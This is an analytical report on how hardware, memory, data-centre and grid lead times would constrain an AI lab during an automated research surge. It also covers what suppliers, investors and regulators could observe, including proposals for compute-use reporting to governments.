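Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates how the wait grows with the size of the order. A lab can rent about a thousand chips within days. Buying tens of thousands takes about half a year, building a data centre for hundreds of thousands takes one to two years, and building a new chip factory takes four to five. As a rule of thumb, each tenfold increase in a lab's compute adds about a year to the wait.

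These estimates use data from mid-2025, and one has proved years too late. Epoch AI expected Meta's Hyperion site to reach more than 1.5 GW in late 2029 or 2030, but the site had passed that size by October 2026.

### Chips and memory

OpenAI's largest chip deals suggest a wait of about a year for first deliveries. According to Tom's Hardware, these were planned for the second half of 2026 under both its letter of intent with Nvidia in September 2025 and its agreement with AMD a month later. The Nvidia deal was for Vera Rubin systems, and NVIDIA (2026) did not announce until 31 May that these were ramping into full production.

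A lab ordering new chips would wait longer for its turn in the queue than for the chips to be made. If factories can double the world's stock of AI chips in about a year, as Davidson and colleagues assume, they could match the illustrative lab's entire stock (11–15% of the AI chips running worldwide at the end of 2025) in six to eight weeks. But other customers have already claimed that output. In November 2025, demand still exceeded supply and cloud companies were sold out, according to DIGITIMES Asia's *Nvidia sees a US$500bn Blackwell–Rubin pipeline through 2026*. To get chips sooner, a lab would have to persuade Nvidia to move it up the queue or buy another customer's place.

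A memory shortage could make the queue longer. AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which stacks memory chips vertically to move data faster with less power. The South Korean company SK Hynix had 58% of the HBM market by revenue in early 2026, according to The Korea Times' *SK hynix to start US AI chip output in 2029* (2026). Its chief executive, Kwak Noh-jung, expects the current memory shortage to last through the end of 2030. He also expects the worst shortage in the industry's history, according to Yang and Li's *SK Hynix CEO sees worst memory shortage in 2027*.

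He and his colleagues attribute this to a lack of factory capacity. Chey Tae-won, the chairman of SK Hynix's parent group, said that obtaining more wafers, the silicon discs from which chips are cut, takes at least four to five years. He expects supply to fall more than 20% short of demand through 2030, according to Digital Watch's *Memory chip shortage could last until 2030, SK chairman warns*. SK Hynix's plant in Indiana fits this timescale. The US government finalised grants for it in December 2024, and the company plans to start volume production in the third quarter of 2029.

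SK Hynix's forecasts deserve some scepticism, because customers who believe that memory will stay scarce will pay the company more and sign longer contracts. Dwarkesh, in *Thoughts on the AI buildout*, warns against underrating how quickly suppliers of data centre components can expand. Even a 20% shortfall leaves most of the memory available to whoever pays enough. For a lab, the shortage probably means a higher price and a less certain delivery date. It has already affected dates slightly. TrendForce, a market research firm, blamed delays to Nvidia's Rubin chips partly on the time needed to test the latest generation of HBM.

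### Buildings and electricity

At the sites in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, the time from the start of construction to 1 GW of capacity ranges from 1 to 3.6 years. The shortest time is xAI's own projection for Colossus 2. A lab that found an empty building could skip only part of this wait. In its work on build times, Epoch AI assumes that builders take 150 days after finishing the roof to fit out the interior, install the racks and connect the network.

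Finding a site and negotiating come first. In January 2025, OpenAI's staff began scouting for sites of 0.8 to 1.2 GW where power would become available in 2026 and 2027. OpenAI and SoftBank did not settle until January 2026 who would build and own one of those sites, in Milam County, Texas.

A shortage of workers could also slow construction. Dwarkesh notes that more than 5,000 people worked on the 1.2 GW Abilene campus, and that 100 GW would need about 417,000 at the same ratio. The United States has about 800,000 electricians. One lab adding a gigawatt would need only about 4,000 workers, so a shortage would mainly delay a lab building at the same time as everyone else.

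A power purchase agreement fixes the supply and price of electricity, but the data centre still needs a connection to the grid. If the electricity will come from a large new power plant, the lab also has to wait for it to be built. Plants of 100 to 1,000 MW have historically taken two to six years to build in the United States, and Epoch AI expects two to three years for AI projects. On-site gas turbines can be quicker. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, OpenAI's Stargate project and Hyperion use gas partly for this reason, and Stargate will probably rely more on the grid later.

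Governments can lengthen the wait without warning, as Texas did in 2026. The National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) reports that on 3 August, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre seeking a grid connection. No more could move forward until the audit was complete. ERCOT, which runs the state's main grid, stopped its connection studies. It also said it would not let data centres start drawing power until it had verified their applications, according to Mondaq's *Texas Large Load Interconnection Update*.

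ERCOT planned to finish the audit by 10 December and present it to the state's utility commission a week later, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026). Even on that schedule, the pause would last more than four months. It could last much longer, because Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa has promised her own moratorium when she takes office in January.

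The pause hurts a lab with a new project much more than one with a project under way. Houston Public Media's *ERCOT says it plans to complete governor's data center audit by December* (2026) lists three exemptions: data centres under construction that already had approval to connect, those that generate their own power, and those outside the ERCOT grid. ServerNews reports that OpenAI's next Texas campus, in Shackelford County, already had all its permits.

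Generating power on site did not avoid every delay. Kern (2026), in *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase*, reports that Abbott also told the state's environmental agency in September to stop issuing these projects the air permits that gas-fired plants need. The agency resumed normal reviews on 16 November.

ERCOT's queue should move faster once speculative projects leave it. Connection requests total 474 GW, more than five times the grid's record demand, and the chair of the utility commission expects much of this load never to arrive. A 2025 state law requires applicants to prove that they control a site and disclose duplicate requests. A lab with a real site and money might therefore wait less than the size of the queue suggests, but nobody could guarantee it a connection date.

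| Step | Typical wait |
|---|---|
| Renting up to about a thousand chips | Hours to days |
| Buying tens of thousands of chips | About 6 months |
| First deliveries from a multi-gigawatt chip deal | About a year |
| Fitting out a finished building | About 5 months |
| Building a site up to 1 GW | 1 to 3.6 years |
| Connecting to the grid | Varies; Texas paused approvals for at least 4 months |
| Building a large power plant | 2 to 3 years |
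| Adding memory or chip factories | 4 to 5 years |

### Which orders would arrive in time

Chan and colleagues calculated that AI progress might take 17 months to become ten times as fast. The next table uses the same assumptions to show how far along the surge would be when new hardware arrived if the lab ordered it on the first day.

| Wait for the hardware | Pace of progress when it arrives | Software doublings completed, of about nine |
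|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.1 times the starting pace | 0.2 |
| 6 months | 1.5 times | 1.4 |
| 12 months | 2.8 times | 3.7 |
| 15 months | 5 times | 5.9 |
| 24 months | Already past 10 times | All |

Progress speeds up most near the end, so even if new hardware took a year to arrive, more than half of the doublings would come after it. A gigawatt site that took two years would be ready too late.

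The lab probably would not order on the first day, though, because it would not know that a surge had begun. After six months, progress would be only 1.5 times as fast as at the start, which the lab could easily mistake for a run of good results. If it ordered then and waited 12 months, the hardware would arrive in month 18. An order placed in month six would help only if it arrived in less than about ten months. That is too soon for a new gigawatt site but possible for tens of thousands of chips. Fifty thousand H100s would enlarge the illustrative lab's fleet by less than 3%.

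Whether new orders could arrive in time depends on how fast the surge is. With the lower return to labour that Forethought assumes, progress would take about six years to become ten times as fast, and even a new memory factory could be ready in time. A sudden fourfold jump in the pace would produce 8 to 16 doublings in the first year, and almost nothing the lab ordered after the jump would arrive soon enough to affect them. A fast surge would therefore have to run on compute that was already in service, on order or available to rent.

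Lead times could also shrink. Epoch AI suggests that robots might speed up construction, that AI systems might improve the design of projects, and that developers could apply for permits before they have funding. It calls the effects of automation very speculative. Better AI researchers would do little to shorten a delay like the one in Texas, where the developers were waiting for officials.

### Why a lab might order years ahead

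Because of these delays, a lab that expects a surge has a reason to order chips and power before the surge starts. Suppose the illustrative lab expects AI systems to take over its research in January 2030 and wants another 1 GW ready by then. Given Epoch AI's range of build times, construction would have to start between mid-2026 and January 2029. The lab would also have to order most of the chips by the end of 2028, and probably earlier if memory was still scarce.

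Ordering early is expensive if the surge never comes, but the lab could use the chips to serve customers or rent them out, as SpaceX has done. The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month* quotes SpaceX's prospectus as calling a contract with Anthropic a way to "monetize unused compute capacity", and says SpaceX expects to sign more like it. Renting brings in less if many labs have spare chips at the same time.

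Investors might still object to a very large advance order. Epoch AI argues that investors prefer to expand in steps, perhaps tenfold at a time, and to check the returns before paying for the next step. A lab could satisfy them more easily by ordering what its sales forecasts justify and deciding later how to divide the chips between customers and research.

An order for chips and power placed in anticipation of an internal research surge would look like ordinary growth. OpenAI's five-year, $300 billion contract with Oracle dates from September 2025, more than a year before it takes effect, according to ServerNews. A company expecting either a research surge or more customers could have signed it.

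### Whether automation raises the demand for chips

Automation can both lower and raise a lab's demand for chips. If software becomes twice as efficient, a lab with a fixed goal, such as serving the same customers with the same model, would need half as many chips. But a lab in a surge has no fixed amount of research to finish, so it has a reason to want more chips now that each one can do more.

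The formula for combining labour with experiment compute gives a rough estimate of how much more an extra chip would be worth. Suppose, as before, that labour and compute start with equal weight and AI researchers raise the illustrative lab's labour 650-fold. If labour replaces compute fairly easily (ρ = 0), one more chip for experiments adds about 25 times as much research as it did before the increase. At ρ = −0.4 it adds about 9 times as much, and at ρ = −1 about 4 times. Abundant AI labour therefore makes chips more valuable for research across the disputed range of ρ, even at values where experiments aren't severely limited by compute.

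However, a faster surge makes it less worthwhile to wait for chips. Doubling the fleet helps as much as doubling software efficiency, which takes about 4.5 months at today's pace. A year into the 17-month surge, doubling software efficiency would take about seven weeks, so the same chip delivery would save the lab much less time. This comparison assumes that software and chips are interchangeable. If the lab could not make progress without large experiments, better software might never replace the missing chips, and even a late delivery would be valuable.

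A lab in a surge would probably pay a lot for chips it could use at once, and less for chips that would arrive in two years. It might still want the later chips, since the easy software improvements could run out by then.

The labs' recent behaviour is consistent with rising demand. Anthropic expanded its compute rapidly in 2026 while AI systems were writing most of its code. Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* listed an agreement with Amazon for up to 5 GW, another with Google and Broadcom for 5 GW from 2027, and $30 billion of capacity on Microsoft's cloud. The figures Stan compares suggest that OpenAI also raised its planned compute spending.

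Anthropic's compute shortage does not show that automated research needs more chips, because customer demand was growing too. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had planned for revenue and usage to grow tenfold a year, but in the first quarter of 2026 they grew at an annualized rate of 80-fold. Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) reports that he blamed this growth for the company's "difficulties with compute", which had led it to limit customers' usage.

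Some of the orders also came too early to be a response to automation. OpenAI signed its Oracle, Nvidia and AMD deals in autumn 2025, and its average employee had made little use of the company's coding agent until that August. OpenAI may have expected automation, but we can't tell from the contracts.

OpenAI's larger spending plan is slightly better evidence, since its president says the company's growth slowed in the first half of 2026 while the plan was expanding. But the plan runs to 2030 and assumes that revenue will rise roughly tenfold, so most of the added compute could still be for customers. Anthropic's heavy spending on research compute shows that research uses a lot of chips, but it doesn't show whether research used more of them because AI systems had taken over the coding.

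Better evidence would come from a lab whose sales were flat. If such a lab added research compute faster as AI systems took over more of the work, customer demand could not explain the increase. Sales at both Anthropic and OpenAI have grown too fast for that comparison.

### Getting compute at short notice

Ordinary cloud rental is fast but far too small for a surge. Epoch AI found that Amazon initially let customers reserve 512 chips for up to two weeks, and that Google allowed reservations of up to 1,024 of its own AI chips. Even if each of those chips matched an H100, they would add less than 0.1% to the illustrative lab's fleet. To get more, a lab has to negotiate with a cloud company or another lab.

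Anthropic got a large amount of compute this way in May 2026, when it rented Colossus 1 from SpaceX. The table combines the dates and estimates in Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026).

| Date | Event | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| 24 April 2024 | Work begins on converting a former Electrolux factory | 0 |
| 2 September 2024 | First large group of chips is running | 100,000 |
| 17 February 2025 | Second group is running | 200,000 |
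| 22 July 2025 | Newer chips bring the site to its full size | 276,000 |
| 6 May 2026 | Anthropic announces that it will rent the whole site | 276,000 |
| 1 June 2026 | Epoch AI assumes that Anthropic is using it | 276,000 |

xAI took about 15 months to build the site up to 276,000 H100-equivalents, but Anthropic took less than a month from the announcement to gain access. (The negotiations must have started earlier, and their length is not public.) For the illustrative lab, the same deal would increase its compute by about 15%.

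Some of the capacity may have arrived a little later. Bloomberg reports that Anthropic paid a reduced fee in May and June while the capacity ramped up. The deal had expanded by then to include chips at Colossus 2, so any delay may have affected only those chips.

SpaceX could offer so much capacity at once because it was moving its own training to Colossus 2. A lab looking for chips during a surge could not count on finding a rival with capacity to spare. If several labs were having surges at the same time, each would probably want to keep its chips.

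The chips available may also suit some work better than others. Large training runs work better on uniform hardware. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* overstates this when it claims that the site's mix of chip types prevented xAI from using it to train its Grok models, since xAI built Colossus to train Grok 3. Anthropic said it would use the new capacity to serve its subscribers, and a mixture matters less for that work. A lab in a surge could likewise serve customers on rented chips and move its own, better-connected clusters to experiments. It could also run AI researchers on the rented chips.

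xAI's original construction of the site shows another way to save time. It had 100,000 H100-equivalents running 131 days after work began, by Epoch AI's dates, partly because the building already existed. The illustrative lab could fit a project like that into a 17-month surge, though it would add only about 6% to its fleet.

Temporary generators can let a lab start its chips before the grid connection is ready, but the lab still needs a fuel supplier and usually a permit from a regulator. At Colossus 1, the third substation was still under construction in October 2025, more than a year after the first chips started running. Epoch AI's sources for the site include a July 2025 permit for gas turbines and an environmental group's appeal against it. Oracle has been sending liquefied natural gas to its AI data centres by truck, according to a ServerNews headline.

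## What suppliers, investors and utilities would learn

A lab that wants more chips, electricity or money has to deal with other companies, but those companies might not find out about a surge. They learn what they need to fill an order, send a bill or judge a loan. They can then work out how much the lab is buying and spending, but very little about what its research is achieving.

Under the earlier assumptions, the illustrative lab's software doubles fewer than three times in a year at today's pace, and up to 16 times if automation initially makes research four times as fast. The lab could have the same chips, power demand and bills in both cases.

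### What each party sees

A chipmaker knows how many chips a lab has ordered, which type, and when they are due. OpenAI's February deal with Nvidia separated 3 GW for inference from 2 GW for training. But inference includes serving customers and running AI systems that do research, so Nvidia couldn't tell from that split how much of the 3 GW would go to research. After delivery, it would learn little about how the lab uses the chips, except through requests for repairs or technical help.

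The company that runs a data centre can see more, because it can measure how much power the chips draw. If it also manages the servers, it may see how busy they are and how much data moves in and out. Customer requests tend to rise and fall with the time of day, whereas AI researchers can work around the clock. If the illustrative lab moved half of its customer compute to AI researchers, an operator might notice a steadier load and less traffic from the internet. But the change would be hard to interpret, because the lab might already fill quiet hours with experiments, and customers who leave their own agents running overnight would also flatten the load.

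How much one supplier can see also depends on how many suppliers the lab has. Close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion of costs in 2025 went to Microsoft, according to Cape Fear Advisors, so Microsoft could follow much of OpenAI's growth from its own invoices. OpenAI has since signed large contracts with Amazon, Oracle and others, and each supplier sees only what OpenAI buys from it.

A utility learns about a new site early, because the developer has to request a connection long before the chips arrive. Once the site is running, the utility measures its total demand. Moving 0.5 GW of chips from serving customers to research would leave that total roughly unchanged. ERCOT has asked Texas data centres to disclose their energy and water use publicly, but those figures wouldn't show what the chips were used for either.

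Lenders and investors are in the best position to notice a surge that takes chips from customers. In the earlier example, moving half of the customer compute turned a yearly surplus into a $14 billion loss without lowering the compute bill. An investor would want to know why the lab was paying for chips that no longer brought in sales. Cunningham and colleagues note that most of the labs' budgets have depended on investors' expectations more than on current revenue. A lab funded this way has to keep explaining its plans to the people who fund it. But the forecasts they receive come from the lab itself, and few investors could check a claim about research progress.

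If the lab instead gave its AI researchers chips it had been using for experiments, its revenue and total spending would stay the same. These parties would have little to notice, except perhaps an operator who could see the servers.

### Which changes would stand out

A new chip order would hardly stand out. OpenAI had announced about 28 GW of capacity by the end of February 2026, so another gigawatt would have added less than 4%.

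An example with invented probabilities shows how much an investor could learn from a large order or a fall in revenue. Suppose the investor thinks there is a 5% chance that a lab is having a surge, and that the lab would place a large order with 95% probability during a surge and 90% otherwise. Seeing the order should leave the estimate at about 5%. Suppose instead that the investor sees revenue fall sharply without an announced cause, which has a 20% probability during a surge and 2% otherwise. The estimate should then rise to about 34%. The fall in revenue is much better evidence than the order, but some other explanation is still more likely.

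Customers who lose access to a lab's products would also look for a reason. When Anthropic limited its customers' usage in 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, blamed unexpectedly fast growth. Outsiders had good reason to believe him, because Anthropic's second-quarter revenue of $11.56 billion was more than it had earned in all the years before 2026, according to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing*. If a lab had restricted access in order to move chips to research, outsiders would expect service to get worse without such a rise in sales.

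Rapid growth was only part of the explanation for the shortage. The prospectus later showed that in the first half of the year Anthropic spent more than twice as much on compute for training, research and internal use as on compute for paying customers. Anthropic could have eased the shortage by giving customers some of that compute. A customer who hits a usage limit cannot tell whether the lab has too few chips or is keeping more of them for research, and Anthropic did not publish the spending figures until October.

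Slower growth is also hard to interpret. When Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter, Mowshowitz pointed to competitors, unpopular models and data retention problems with one of those models, and mentioned claims that demand is weaker in summer. Some people accused Anthropic of hiding the quarter by leaving it out of its first public prospectus. Mowshowitz thought the company had not had time to prepare full accounts, and it added the results a week later.

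OpenAI also had a difficult first half of 2026. Its president, Greg Brockman, said it had struggled to gain ground in agentic coding, where Anthropic's Claude Code was prominent (Ryan, *OpenAI Could Go Public In 2027 As Greg Brockman Signals IPO Readiness*). During roughly the same months, the share of OpenAI's research compute used for internal coding inference grew 100-fold. An outsider who took the weak sales as a sign that OpenAI was using more AI in its own research would have been correct, but that use probably wasn't why sales were weak. The public learned of the increase because OpenAI announced it in July.

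Outsiders would also have to guess why a release was delayed. The lab might be keeping a strong model for its own research, or it might need more safety tests, lack the chips to serve the model, or be disappointed with the results.

### What a lab has to disclose

How soon outsiders get financial information depends on whether the lab is private, preparing to sell shares or already listed.

| Status | What the public receives | Example |
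|---|---|---|
| Private | What the company announces, plus leaks and other companies' filings | OpenAI |
| Confidential draft prospectus | Usually no more than a short notice | Anthropic, June to October 2026 |
| Public prospectus | Accounts, main contracts and risks | Anthropic, from 26 October 2026 |
| Listed | Results every quarter | Anthropic, after its public offering |
| Part of a listed parent | Results for the whole group | Google DeepMind, Meta's AI lab, xAI |

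A private lab must give its investors and lenders whatever their contracts require, but it has much more freedom over what it tells the public. Brockman could announce that OpenAI's annualized revenue had risen 70% in a quarter without publishing the accounts behind the figure. OpenAI voluntarily announced its confidential prospectus in June because it expected the news to leak, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Confidential IPO Filing Joins Race for Largest Public Listing Ever* (2026).

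The public learns little when a company first prepares to sell shares. On 1 June, Anthropic announced that it had submitted a draft prospectus, but gave no financial figures. It published the prospectus almost five months later. US rules require a company to publish its prospectus and all earlier confidential drafts at least 15 days before it starts presenting the offering to investors, as AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* explains. Readers can then compare the drafts to see what the company changed, but only shortly before the sale.

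Other companies' filings can reveal a lab's spending before the lab's own filings do. SpaceX published its financial information in late May, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Files S-1 With SEC For Proposed IPO*. SpaceX's prospectus gave the price of its compute contract with Anthropic, $1.25 billion a month, about five months before Anthropic published its accounts. The contract is one of Anthropic's largest costs, and SpaceX had to disclose it to investors because it was a major source of SpaceX's income.

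Anthropic's prospectus was 400 pages long, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic's IPO prospectus*, but readers arrived at different totals for its compute commitments. Kahawatungu added up the named contracts and got roughly $637 billion, while Mowshowitz put the commitments at about $800 billion. Anthropic's later total of $900.9 billion also included other purchases and leases. Mowshowitz concluded from the filing that Anthropic's core plan was for AI to improve itself, and that the company expected to lose to rivals if this failed. Investors therefore knew Anthropic's goal but had no standard way to measure its progress.

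Quarterly accounts could reveal a large transfer of chips from customers to research. In the first half of 2026, about 71% of the Anthropic compute spending that Tom's Hardware could classify went to research, training and internal use, and the rest went to serving paying customers. If Anthropic had moved half of its customer compute to research, the 71% share would have risen to about 86%. Investors would see such a change in the next results if the company kept publishing the same breakdown.

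A lab inside a larger listed company is harder to follow. If Google took chips from its cloud business for DeepMind, shareholders might see slower cloud growth, but a general chip shortage would have the same effect. SpaceX reports its total computing capacity and the rent it receives, but investors can learn little from these figures about how xAI uses the chips it keeps.

### Suppliers that own shares in the lab

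Some suppliers would have a financial interest in what they noticed. Forbes India reports that Amazon and Nvidia invested in OpenAI under agreements that also committed OpenAI to using their products. Amazon, for example, invested $50 billion, and OpenAI expanded its Amazon cloud contract by $100 billion. Amazon committed another $25 billion to Anthropic in April, according to the investment firm InterCapital.

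An investor that also sells compute has reason to encourage a surge, because it would sell more chips or cloud services and its shares in the lab would probably become more valuable. If it saw early signs of a surge, it could offer the lab more capacity or invest more money.

A supplier that noticed a surge would have less reason to tell the public. Customers expect suppliers to keep their business private, and contracts usually require it. Publicity might also attract regulators, or competitors who want the same chips. The companies best placed to notice a surge could also be among those that gain most if it continues.

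Suppliers' interests can also conflict with the lab's. Amazon, Google and SpaceX develop their own AI models, so they might respond to signs of a surge by giving more chips to their own researchers. Broadcom could owe lenders money if Anthropic stopped paying for its equipment, so it would have good reason to ask why Anthropic's sales were falling. It would probably ask in private, so the public might learn nothing unless Broadcom had to warn its own shareholders.

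### Replacing guesswork with reports

Governments could instead require labs to report how they use their compute, an option Chan and colleagues propose they consider. Labs would send standard reports to officials and independent auditors showing, among other things, how their research spending divides among people, compute for experiments and compute for running AI systems that do research. Current reporting laws either cover internal research poorly or don't specify which figures companies must provide.

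The figures would show a change that does not appear in suppliers' records. The table applies the proposal to the illustrative lab. It assumes that each of the lab's 2,000 researchers costs $1 million a year, and it excludes final training runs.

| Research spending per year | Before | After half of customer compute moves to AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| People | $2.0 billion (16%) | $2.0 billion (11%) |
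| Experiments | $9.6 billion (75%) | $9.6 billion (51%) |
| AI researchers | $1.2 billion (9%) | $7.2 billion (38%) |

Outsiders could also use the last row to estimate how close the lab was to self-sustaining acceleration. Older estimates cited by Cunningham and colleagues imply that one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index is worth roughly 15–30% more AI researchers. If the lab divides its budget efficiently, multiplying that percentage by the AI researchers' share of spending gives the increase in research effort from each point. This is about 1–3% before the move and 6–11% after it. Acceleration needs roughly 15%, so the lab would have come much closer but not reached it.

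*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures, two of which concern compute. The first is how a company divides its compute among the stages of training, evaluation, experiments, internal inference and serving customers. Comparing internal inference with customer inference helps distinguish automated research from ordinary growth. The second is the capital share, the percentage of all research spending that goes to compute.

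The division of a lab's compute would be more useful than the capital share for detecting a surge. At the illustrative lab, the transfer in the table raises internal inference from 5% to 30% of the lab's compute. With final training runs included, it raises the capital share only from 86% to 90%, because compute already accounts for most of the spending. The capital share can also rise for other reasons, such as larger training runs or more expensive chips.

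Neither measure would detect a surge that came only from better models. If a new model made every AI researcher four times as productive, the lab could leave its compute and spending unchanged. Chan and colleagues therefore also want reports on the share of research contributions that AI systems produce and on how quickly algorithms become more efficient.

Cost is probably the weakest objection to such reports. Companies already track research spending for budgets and taxes, and compute use for planning. Sorting the compute into categories would take more work. For example, when a model generates attempts at a task and learns from them, one lab might count the computation as training and another as inference. Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest software that labels each job on a cluster, but companies would also have to agree on what the labels mean.

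Commercial secrecy is a more serious concern, because competitors could learn from a breakdown of compute how large a lab's resources are and how productively it uses them. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* recommends confidential reports to governments, possibly published as industry totals. Totals would protect the companies but could hide a surge at one of them. If five equal-sized labs each spent 9% of their research budgets on AI researchers and one raised its share to 38%, the average would rise only to about 15%. Officials or auditors would need each lab's figures to detect the change.

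Labs might also report inaccurate figures. Chan, Padarath and colleagues warn that companies could understate automation because they fear government intervention, and suggest that independent organisations check the results. Suppliers' invoices and electricity meter readings can confirm a lab's total compute, but an auditor would still need access to the lab's own systems to check how it divides that compute.

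Reports would also arrive late. Anthropic added its third-quarter results to its prospectus more than a month after the quarter ended. On that schedule, the newest figures would be about four months old by the time the next report came out. In the last four months of the 17-month calculation, research speeds up from about three times the starting pace to ten times. Monthly reports would reduce the delay, and auditors working inside the lab could reduce it further. Chan and colleagues compare such auditors to the inspectors that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at power plants.

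A government could misuse what it learned. Chan and colleagues warn that badly designed rules could let a government slow research at every company except one it favoured, and confidential reports would help it identify which companies were ahead. Lawmakers could reduce this risk by giving one body the power to collect figures and another the power to stop research. Independent auditors who received the same reports could check whether officials treated companies equally, but could not force officials to do so.
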